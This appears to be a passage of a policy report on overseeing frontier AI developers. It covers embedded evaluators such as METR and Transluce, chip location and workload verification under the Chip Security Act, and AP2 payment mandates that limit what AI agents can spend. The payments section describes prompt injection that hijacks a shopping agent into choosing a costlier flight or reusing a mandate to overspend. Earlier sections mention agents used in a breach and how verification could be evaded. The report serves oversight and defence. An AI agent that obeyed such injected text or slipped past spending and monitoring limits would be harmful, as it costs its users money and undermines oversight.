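Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's was higher because it included newer models that the company hadn't released. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, so messier research may not have sped up as much.

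Readers can't resolve these doubts themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR responded by publishing a table of which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep them from a government, which could read them in confidence.

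METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems of sample size and framing. In November, METR assessed the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further and said the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

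Anthropic still decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and McCandlish promised a company report on the question within weeks. The company was also preparing to sell shares at the time, and investors might well welcome the news that its models speed up its research. The finding therefore does not clearly show whether Anthropic would tolerate a finding that hurt it commercially.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and how much they can read

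Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture, its partner since September, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator shouldn't own equity in the company it examines. That rule removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to be tactful, as METR's account of its pilot shows.

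The teams are also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. Whether he is right depends on what they are looking for. Six people can estimate how common something is from a few hundred random examples. Rare events are much harder. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs at a frequency f, an evaluator needs to read about

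n ≈ 3 ÷ f

transcripts. If each of the six reads 100 transcripts a day, they get through 600. For a behaviour that turns up once in 10,000 transcripts, they need 30,000 transcripts, or 50 working days. For one that turns up once in a million, they need three million, which would take 20 years.

Evaluators therefore have to let AI agents do much of the reading, as METR and Redwood did when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. The two groups reported that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

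An employee may know which of the million transcripts to read, so talking to staff can narrow the search. OpenAI's list of authorised employees is therefore probably a bigger handicap than the size of the teams. TechCrunch reported in October 2026 on OpenAI's disputed dismissal of safety researchers. Whatever the reasons for it, a researcher who saw colleagues leave this way may hesitate to volunteer anything to an assessor, especially if the assessor must tell OpenAI about the approach.

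These arrangements can also lapse, and a company that disliked a report could decline to renew. Transluce's six weeks will end by late January. Both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

The evaluators also can't stop a breach. If METR's staff found a dangerous training run, they could warn the company's managers and later publish their findings, subject to redactions. Transluce can take a disagreement over its access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* described the same problem in testing before release, where outside testers couldn't verify the final safeguards and companies were free to ignore their advice. Evaluators can help detect and attribute a breach, but the company would have to stop it unless a regulator learned enough from the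 published findings to act.

Apollo Research makes a good case for accepting some of these limits. A developer can't publish the details of its training, so its claims about them are hard to believe. A trusted outsider can read the details and publish only the conclusion. One expert group could also review several developers and learn from each, which no company's own staff can do. But Apollo acknowledges that this would require such reviews to become normal across the industry.

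### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that American bank examiners work for government agencies. The law entitles them to see a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and their agencies can fine a bank, order it to stop a practice, or remove its executives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, can order a reactor to shut down. A bank can't restrict its examiners to speaking with approved staff, or end the arrangement after six weeks.

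The comparison is less damaging on money, because many banks and reactor operators pay fees that fund the agencies supervising them. Payment by the industry needn't ruin an inspector's independence if the company doesn't choose the inspector or set the fee. Government funding would help, but preventing companies from choosing their evaluators would probably help more.

Evaluators can tell the public more than bank examiners can. American bank examiners' reports are generally confidential, so customers may learn of a serious problem only when the bank fails. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's threshold within a week of finishing its work. A law that made evaluators government inspectors could easily give them more access but leave the public knowing less, unless it also gave them a right to publish.

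The European Commission already has powers closer to a bank examiner's. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can fine a company that refuses them access. But these experts would stay only for a particular evaluation. The dispute over whether the AI Act covers models still in testing would also affect the kind of work that OpenAI paused in September.

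## Chips that report their location or workload: from the Chip Security Act to inference-only chips

Outside evaluators depend on the people and records that a company lets them reach. An AI chip can send a signed message about itself at any time, so engineers could perhaps check where it is, and even what it is doing, without an on-site inspector.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates three things an official might want to verify: where a chip is, who is using it, and whether they are using it for something prohibited. Congress has concentrated on location, which is the easiest of the three to measure but reveals the least about what a developer does with its models.

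### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of both US parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, describes a typical route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, imports the chips legally. Smugglers then relabel them and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. A training run on 10,000 Nvidia H100s could reach the European training threshold in about a month.

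A House committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By November the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues attribute the bill's growing support to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US authorities were investigating for smuggling (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

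On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to keep the Act in the final defence package. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that the chip bills had changed little in the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The most detailed wording comes from an earlier stage. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gave the Commerce Department four ways to verify that an exported chip has not gone to a forbidden country:

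- Auditors periodically visit the approved site and count the chips.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States, or another that Commerce considers reliable, periodically declares that it can account for all its chips.
- A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a signal (a ping) and uses the reply to check its location.
- Commerce accepts some other method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

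A ping or an audit lets officials learn something for themselves, while a declaration relies on the company's word, backed by the threat of export penalties. Commerce could choose different methods for different countries and companies, so the law's effect would depend heavily on its choices.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that a company warned of a visit could move things before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection rests on the word "periodic", which appears in both the March and the June texts.

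The deadlines are also generous. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until about July 2027 to recommend methods, until September to propose rules and until December to finish them. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement. Commerce could require better methods later, but Rehman calculates that these might not become compulsory for about four years.

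Some requirements became weaker between March and June. The version the House committee approved, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce to make companies report any chip whose location they could not confirm. Huizenga's June text only allows Commerce to do so. It also allows, but does not require, a government record of the location and user of every exported chip.

Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch", a hardware change, or anything else that might hinder a chip's operation. It also does not cover chips inside the United States, which has about 54% of the world's data-centre capacity by Synergy Research Group's estimate. Officials would therefore learn nothing from the Act about Colossus 2 in Memphis or Amazon's site in Indiana. The Act targets smuggling and would have to be much broader to limit training or internal use.

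### Nvidia's changing position

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA, 2026).

Nvidia's engineers may have disagreed. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked. Foster has an interest in the bill, so his account would be weak evidence on its own.

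Nvidia's products support him, though. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets the owner of many GPUs monitor their condition. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* said the software was optional at first.

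On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive testified to Congress, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Even if each were worth three H100s, they would make up only about 1.5% of the world's stock, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to 20.2 million H100s.

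Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that pings were the cheapest of the bill's main options, according to Infobae. MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to get around.

### How a delay limits a distance

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. A ping has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no further away than

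distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark server.

Suppose an export licence allows a chip to be in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore, about 320 km away. A straight cable would carry a signal there and back in 3.2 milliseconds, but real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so suppose the reply takes seven milliseconds. Officials can then conclude that the chip is within 700 km of Singapore, an area that includes most of Peninsular Malaysia and no part of China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

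A fast reply is strong evidence because no signal can beat the speed of light in the cable. A slow one proves very little, since the network may simply be busy. Suppose officials ping 100,000 honest chips every day and 1% of the replies come too late. They would have 1,000 false alarms a day. If they looked into a chip only after three late replies in a row, and the delays were independent, they would expect about one false alarm every ten days:

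100,000 × 0.01³ = 0.1 a day

Delays aren't fully independent, because a damaged cable slows every chip that uses it, so the true number would be higher.

The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark server there could rule out China only if the chip's reply arrived in less than about 1.4 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time for delays in the equipment along the way. Several landmark servers in different directions would narrow the area, though a site beside the border might still need an auditor.

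The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objects that location technology is brittle and untested at scale, and that users can easily fake locations that devices report themselves or that software infers from a network's layout. Timed replies avoid that weakness if they really come from the chip in question. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answers that prototypes already work on the H100, and that companies can't demand proof at global scale before anyone is allowed to deploy the technology. That seems right, but a prototype shows that chips can be located when their owners cooperate, and is weaker evidence of what happens when an owner tries to mislead officials.

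Under the Act, Commerce would learn where a diverted chip was but could not switch it off. It could punish the exporter and refuse further sales, but only if officials were willing to act. Enforcement can also be slow. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and Commerce didn't put the company on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues.

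### How a chip could sign a record of its work

One version of the Chip Security Act raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an article in DQIndia by the technology trade association ITI, argued that even hinting at reports to Washington on what American chips were computing would worry foreign customers. Huizenga's June text omits the phrase. But anyone who wants to limit training or internal use would have to bring the idea back, because a chip's location alone doesn't show whether it is being used for either.

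The starting point would be attestation, which works in five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a protected part of the chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. An inspector's computer sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The protected part calculates a fingerprint of the software that the chip has loaded.
4. It signs the random number and the fingerprint with the secret key.
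5. The inspector's computer checks the signature against the public key and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.

Remote attestation proves that a particular chip is running particular software. Nvidia already offers a signed check of this kind as part of Fleet Intelligence, according to daily.dev. Customers can use it to confirm that a GPU is genuine and unaltered, but the result doesn't show whether the GPU is training a model or answering a user's question.

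To learn that, engineers would have to add a recording program and make it part of the approved software. When a developer loaded a model, the program would record the fingerprint of its weights. It would then log how long the model ran, how much text it processed, and fingerprints of the inputs and outputs. The chip would sign this log. Inspectors could then check the list of jobs without reading anybody's conversations.

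### Recomputing a sample

Inspectors could test such a log by rerunning some of the recorded work. The developer first hands over the complete log, so that it can't change an entry later. The inspectors pick entries at random, and the developer supplies the matching weights and inputs to a secure computer, perhaps inside its own building. That computer repeats the work and reports only whether the results match. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the inspectors would have to agree in advance on how large a difference to accept.

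If a fraction f of the logged work is false and inspectors check n random pieces of it, the chance of catching at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 1% of the log false, 300 checks give

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

This holds however long the log is, which is why recomputation looks practical. If each piece were one minute of work on eight chips, recomputing 300 of them would take 40 chip-hours. In a large training run, a one-minute piece on 10,000 chips would take 167 chip-hours, so a trusted cluster of 100 chips would need at least an hour and 40 minutes to recompute each one.

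The inspectors must also sample in proportion to computation. Suppose a log lists 10,000 jobs, and one false entry accounts for 1% of all the computation. Inspectors who picked 300 jobs at random would have only a 3% chance of including that entry, compared with 95% if they picked 300 equal slices of chip time at random.

At the largest sites, inspectors would need to detect misreporting of less than 1% of the chips. Colossus 2 has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, and 1% of them could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 26 days at 40% of peak speed. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to detect misreporting of 0.1% with the same confidence, which is still practical.

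No number of checks will find work that the developer never logged. To detect it, inspectors need an independent figure for how much work the site could have done. They could compare the total logged chip-hours with the number of chips in the building multiplied by the hours in the month. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a gap of 10% is equivalent to 1,000 chips working full time, which would take about 290 days to reach the European threshold. Repairs and idle time will account for some of the gap, and records of electricity use and network traffic would help to show how much. None of this covers data centres that the inspectors don't know about.

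### Limiting the links between chips

Another approach is to make some kinds of work slow in the first place. When a developer trains a large model on thousands of chips, the chips must keep combining what each has learned. Suppose the model has 500 billion parameters and the chips exchange one byte for each at every step, or 500 gigabytes. Over a link of 400 gigabits per second, that takes 10 seconds. Over a link of one gigabit per second, it takes more than an hour:

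500 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 4,000 seconds

For 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take about 12 days on the fast link and nearly 13 years on the slow one. These figures are simplified, since real clusters use many links at once and overlap communication with calculation, but they show the difference in scale. An answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes of text, so the slow link would hardly delay it.

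The rule couldn't slow every link, because one copy of a large model needs several chips to run, and DeepSeek-R1 needs at least nine H100s. A regulator might instead let chips communicate at full speed within groups of perhaps 64 and slow the traffic between groups. One group of 64 H100s would take about 12 years to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% of their peak speed.

Such a limit would hold back the main pre-training run more than reinforcement learning, which is easier to split between machines. Research on distributed training, which Rahman warned about, could also reduce how often chips need to communicate, and the limit would then have to fall over time, much like a compute threshold. The Chip Security Act wouldn't help introduce the limit, because Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require anything that hinders a chip's functions.

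### Inference-only chips

A "hardwired pause", proposed in October 2026, would go further and rely on inference-only chips, which could run trained models but not train new ones. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter and token. Four of them work out how to adjust the parameter, and an inference-only chip could leave out whatever hardware those four need. In an extreme design, the manufacturer would fix one model's weights in the circuits, so the chip could run only that model.

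Inspectors could examine an inference-only chip's design once, at the factory, and wouldn't need to read its logs or send it commands afterwards. Customers could still use chatbots, and their privacy would be preserved. Nobody could use the mechanism to switch off a hospital's computers in another country.

But the restriction has to be physical. A chip that is merely better at inference than at training can still do the multiplication that training requires, so a developer could train on it, though less efficiently. Physical restrictions also make mistakes permanent. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in a model a month after the factory had built it into 100,000 chips, the owner could add filters around the model but couldn't retrain it. And inference-only chips wouldn't restrict the millions of ordinary chips already in use, so a pause would need some way to collect, supervise or wear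 out those chips.

Where ordinary chips remain, inspectors could instead try to verify that they are doing only inference. That would slow training only under several conditions:

- The inspectors know of nearly every large cluster, including those built with chips that companies bought before the rules began.
- The logs account for nearly every chip-hour at each site.
- Each job runs a model from an approved list, and inspectors recompute a random sample.
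- Somebody can act on a discrepancy in less time than a forbidden training run would take.

The size of the unexplained gap decides whether the last condition is realistic. If inspectors can't account for a share u of a site's computing speed, the time available to them is

time = threshold ÷ (u × speed actually achieved)

At Colossus 2, a run could pass 10^26 FLOP in about 260 days if u is 1%, or about seven years if u is 0.1%. Reading the log every quarter would be soon enough in both cases. For the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the times fall to about 26 days and 260 days, so quarterly checks would be too slow if u is 1%.

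### What hardware would show about internal use

All these methods deal with chips, but the harder problem in the cases of OpenAI and SB 53 was what companies did with models internally. Hardware would help with part of that problem.

| Method | What it could tell a regulator about internal use | What else the regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Location reports | Which building the chips are in | Who rents them |
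| Attestation with a signed log | Which model ran, on how many chips and for how long | Who was using it, and whether the public has access to it |
| Recomputation | That the declared model produced the declared output | What staff or agents did with the output |
| Link limits or inference-only chips | That a large new training run on those chips is unlikely | How much of the inference served the company's own staff |

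The most useful entry is probably the log of which models ran. In the summer of 2026, only OpenAI knew about its unreleased research model. If a regulator had received signed logs each week, an official would have seen the fingerprint of an unfamiliar model and could have asked what it was. The logs would provide roughly the list of internal models that California could ask for, but with evidence beyond the company's word.

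Changing a single weight gives a model a new fingerprint, so a developer that fine-tunes a model every night would create about 90 fingerprints a quarter for what its engineers think of as one model. The log would have to record which weights came from which, and how much training lay between them, or officials would have too many new entries to review.

An official would have learned much less from the log about the break-in at Hugging Face. An agent attacks a website by writing commands, which the chip processes like any other text. Similarly, a customer might ask a model for a script to clean up a sales database, while an agent inside the laboratory writes a script to clean up training data for the next model. Both may be using the same model on the same kind of chip and producing about the same amount of text, so an inspector looking at the hardware couldn't tell which request was AI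 research.

So a rule that limited how far AI systems may help to build their successors would need records that begin outside the chip. For each job, the company would have to keep:

- the account that made the request, and whether it belonged to a customer, an employee or another agent
- the tools and files that the agent could use
- what happened to the result, such as code that entered the training system or an experiment that the agent started
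- the person who approved that step, if anyone did

Officials could test some of these with the same sampling arithmetic. If a company labels 80% of its inference as work for customers, inspectors could take 300 random pieces of that work and look for a matching customer account and bill. If 1% of the labels were false, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Because inspectors would learn about customers' business, they would probably have to do the check on the company's premises and report only the number of mismatches.

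The other records are harder to check. Deciding whether an experiment "contributed" to the next model takes judgement, and the raters who disagree over how much research Claude leads would disagree over this too. The embedded evaluators described earlier, who have access to code and staff, would have to check these records because the chip can't. Hardware would make their work easier by showing them that the set of jobs they were sampling from was complete.

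Kwon and Casper's proposed limit on the total computation a company uses internally is better suited to hardware checks. A regulator could read total chip-hours from signed logs and the internal share from account labels, and check a sample of the labels. The amount of computation would still be only a rough measure of risk.

### How far the technology has got

Location checks are the most mature of these methods, with demonstrations on H100s and Nvidia's software on more than 100,000 GPUs. Workload checks are much further behind. The RAND report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. According to the report, governments could eventually use these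 layers to verify rules on large-scale AI, but engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Each layer is likely to fail sometimes, but if each missed 30% of breaches and the failures were independent, all six together would miss fewer than one in a thousand (0.3^6). Real failures would overlap, for example if a company controlled both the devices and the staff.

Older chips, such as the Hopper-generation H100, are an immediate problem. Nvidia planned to offer its location feature first on Blackwell, its 2024 generation, which has more security features for attestation than the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. The signed integrity check in Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin.

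The Chip Security Act would do little to close this gap. Its main requirement applies to chips exported or transferred after the rules take effect, so a GPU that arrived in Malaysia in 2024 and stays there might never need a tracking mechanism. Commerce could still check its location, but would have to start from sales records, and perhaps an auditor's visit.

Tampering is harder to assess, because a chip's owner has it in a locked building for years. A chip's signature is reliable only while its key stays secret. If every chip has its own key, someone who extracts one can impersonate only that chip, which hardly matters. A flaw in software that all the chips share would be far more serious, since it could make every signature unreliable at once. Seals, cameras and surprise inspections would help, as they do at nuclear sites. Huizenga's text would have Commerce study how much it costs to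 defeat each method at scale, which is the right thing to measure, but the first results would not be due for two years.

### Secrecy and distrust

Even accurate records can be misused. A thief or a foreign air force could use a list of chip locations, and a list of jobs could reveal which experiments a company considers promising. Fingerprints and sealed computers limit what inspectors see, but relying on a sealed computer means trusting whoever built it.

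That is a serious obstacle between the United States and China. On 31 July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. They cited unnamed American experts who claimed that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, according to Fortune (2025). They also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking. Seven months later the American chip industry was telling Congress that such technology was untested. The regulators and the industry both had reasons to say what they did, and neither claim is good evidence of how well the technology works.

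If the United States and China ever agreed to limit training, neither would be likely to accept a report signed by the other's chips. Inspectors from both might accept a separate device that each side had examined, which is one attraction of RAND's attached monitors. American export rules also can't cover chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves. Huizenga's text addresses the commercial side of this problem by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American companies while foreign chips without tracking sell in large numbers.

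Distrust grows when a mechanism can control a chip as well as report on it. Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would propose a stricter law requiring anyone running an advanced chip to have a licence and each chip to verify its licence before connecting. Unlike the current bill, this would provide a way to stop a smuggled chip remotely.

It would also give whoever issues the licences power over much of the world's computing. President Macron's complaint about an American "switch" concerned one company's models, while a licence for chips would affect every model that ran on them, including open ones that nobody can otherwise recall. Critics of chip controls often cite the Clipper chip, a device from the 1990s that would have let the US government decrypt phone calls. Only one commercial phone used it, and political support collapsed because of the security risks.

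A shorter licence would limit the use of smuggled chips more tightly but leave legitimate users more exposed. With a 30-day licence, a diverted chip could work for at most a month. A hospital with the same chips would have up to a month to find another supplier if the US government refused to renew its licence or an attacker took the licensing servers offline. A one-day licence would cut both periods to a day or less.

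## Limits on what agents can spend: signed payment mandates

Spending is one of the easiest parts of an AI agent's delegated authority to limit, because a bank can refuse one purchase and leave everything else working. A chip licence, by contrast, would affect every program running on the chip. To apply more than a simple cap, though, the bank needs to know that an agent is paying and what its user allowed it to buy. Card payments don't routinely carry the user's instructions to an agent, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

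Several companies are trying to add this information. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2 sets rules for the messages between an agent, a shop and the payment companies, and it relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, and released version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while its user is away.

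### A $200 flight, step by step

Suppose a woman in Chicago wants to fly to Denver next Friday for at most $200. She will be in meetings all day, so she lets an agent buy the ticket without asking her again. Under the rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent finds three suitable flights and drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the flights, the airline and a quantity of one. The payment mandate sets a maximum of $200, names the airline as the only payee and expires after a set time.
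2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no AI model involved, shows her the terms. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
3. One of the fares drops to $189, and the airline sends the agent a signed offer for a seat.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates, one for that seat and one for a payment of $189. It uses its own key, the only one that her open mandates allow.
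5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies her card details, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures, expiry, payee and amount, then issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent gives the airline the token and the checkout mandates, and the airline checks that the flight is on her list.
7. The airline's payment processor checks that the token matches the purchase and takes the money. The airline and the processor each return a signed receipt.

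If she had been available, she could have approved the $189 ticket itself, and the agent would not have needed open mandates. AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives a similar example with a $200 cap, a $199 purchase and a mandate that expires after one hour.

### Why the cap holds

If the fare had been $215, the purchase would have failed at the fifth step. The credential provider's software would compare the fare with the cap and refuse, however many times the agent asked. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message hijacks an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. The user doesn't have to trust the agent to respect the cap, as long as the companies responsible for her mandates check them correctly.

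A prepaid card, a much older technology, would enforce the same $200 cap. Mandates also limit the seller, the item and the time, and they give the parties evidence to use in a dispute.

The cap does well on all five steps of the enforcement chain. Two people would agree that a $215 payment exceeds a $200 cap. The credential provider detects the breach before any money moves, and the agent's key links the attempt to a particular mandate. Refusing the payment stops the breach. The penalty hardly matters, because an agent that never gets the money gains nothing, so G in the deterrence arithmetic is zero.

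Limits on quality are much harder to define. American Express plans to protect customers from charges caused by an agent's error, but claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as to buy the "best" item, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). Customers would also have to try to return the purchase before making a claim. The industry has not yet settled who pays when an authorised agent makes the wrong transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce*.

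An attacker can also do harm without exceeding the cap. If hidden text on a website persuades the agent to choose a $199 flight over an equally good one at $120, the user loses $79 even though every signature is valid. Thoughtworks' *Why agentic payments require an executable model of organizational authority* reports that researchers testing AP2 manipulated the information an agent used to make purchasing decisions. AP2's defence is that the limits cap the worst possible loss.

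A hijacked agent might exceed that bound by using the same $200 mandate at five checkouts within an hour, spending $1,000 in total. Under AP2, the agent's own software is not supposed to do this, but the credential provider, card network and payment processor are allowed, not required, to reject overlapping mandates. AP2 also defines a total budget for repeat purchases, and whoever enforces it has to keep a running total. If a mandate allowed payment from cards at two different banks, each bank might count only the purchases on its own card. A regulator could close much of this gap by requiring providers to reject overlapping mandates and share their totals.

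### Who holds which record

After the flight purchase, several companies hold evidence of what the user delegated, and financial regulators already have access to some of it. The last column of this table broadly describes the situation in the United States.

| Holder | Record under AP2 | What it shows | How a financial regulator could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Bank statement and the history in the agent's app | Amount, merchant and date | From the user, for example with a complaint |
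| Agent provider | Both mandates, both receipts and usually the conversation | All the limits, and what she asked for in her own words | Usually by subpoena during an investigation |
| Merchant | Checkout mandate and receipt | Item, price, time limit, and whether she approved this purchase or only the limits | Usually by subpoena |
| Credential provider | Payment mandate and receipt | Cap, amount, merchant, time limit and the same information about approval | By routine examination if it is a bank, otherwise often by subpoena |
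| Card network and payment processor | Payment mandate and receipt, if the network takes part | The same as the credential provider | Partly by examination, where they provide services to banks |
| Bank that issued the card | Payment request, and the mandate if another company forwards it | Amount and merchant, and perhaps a marker that an agent was involved | By routine examination |

Payment records are the easiest for a regulator to get, and they also show the spending cap and whether a person approved the purchase. A regulator could use them to measure how much authority people delegate to agents. For example, if it randomly sampled 1,000 agent payments from a large bank's records and found that people had individually approved 300, it could estimate that people approved 30% of the bank's agent payments, give or take about three percentage points, without asking any AI company.

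However, a regulator can only get records that somebody has kept. AP2 leaves open how long companies should keep mandates and how they should retrieve them. Banking rules require banks to keep many payment records for years, but a merchant might delete a checkout mandate as soon as the return period ends. The payment mandate shows only that the user allowed $200 for the airline, so the regulator would need the checkout mandate to learn which flights she had accepted.

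The evidence that a person approved a payment is also not always independent of the company that provides the agent. AP2 lets the user sign with a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank, but it also lets the company sign with its own key and vouch that she consented. A regulator could use the company's signature to prove that it made this claim, but would have to take the company's word that the claim was true.

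### Adoption in late 2026

AP2 is still at an early stage. In July, *AP2*, by the software company Lumar, classed the protocol's adoption as "early pilots" with a flat trend. Google's sample programs simulate the payment companies. In the Universal Commerce Protocol, a companion standard for shopping by agents, mandates apply only if both the business and the agent's platform support them, according to its documentation.

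Mastercard has two schemes. Agent Pay, for consumers, uses a record of the customer's authorisation called Verifiable Intent. In a live test, an agent used it to buy a cup of coffee, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026, lets a business give each agent its own credentials and spending limits, which the system enforces at the point of payment. In a Singapore pilot, an agent bought digital services this way. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, as Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains. The two companies' approaches may therefore converge.

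Visa's scheme is further from a rulebook that outsiders could examine. In November it extended its Agentic Ready programme to merchants and payment companies, with more than 140 participants, according to Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*. The participants are testing whether existing systems can recognise and process agents' payments. One of them, the payments company Unlimit, is also testing refunds and disputes, according to The Paypers' *Unlimit joins Visa programme to test AI agent payments*.

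American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, in October. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the customer's approved instructions set the scope of the card credential that the agent receives, so the issuer knows the limits before the purchase. The company had no live integrations at the time.

Visa's figure of 140 is a number of organisations, not purchases, and one coffee purchase is too little data to estimate a fraud rate. Even 300 purchases with no fraud would show only that the true rate was probably below about 1%, by the same arithmetic that applies to rare behaviour in transcripts. Fraud and dispute figures will be more informative once people use these schemes for everyday shopping, which many are reluctant to do. PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only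 37% would let it authorise the payment.

### Agents that look like people

A user's own cap works because she gives the agent a restricted credential. A government would find it harder to limit all agents. Suppose a law required a person to approve any agent purchase over $500. Banks could enforce this on payments that carried a mandate, but an agent that typed an ordinary card number into a website would look like the cardholder to the bank.

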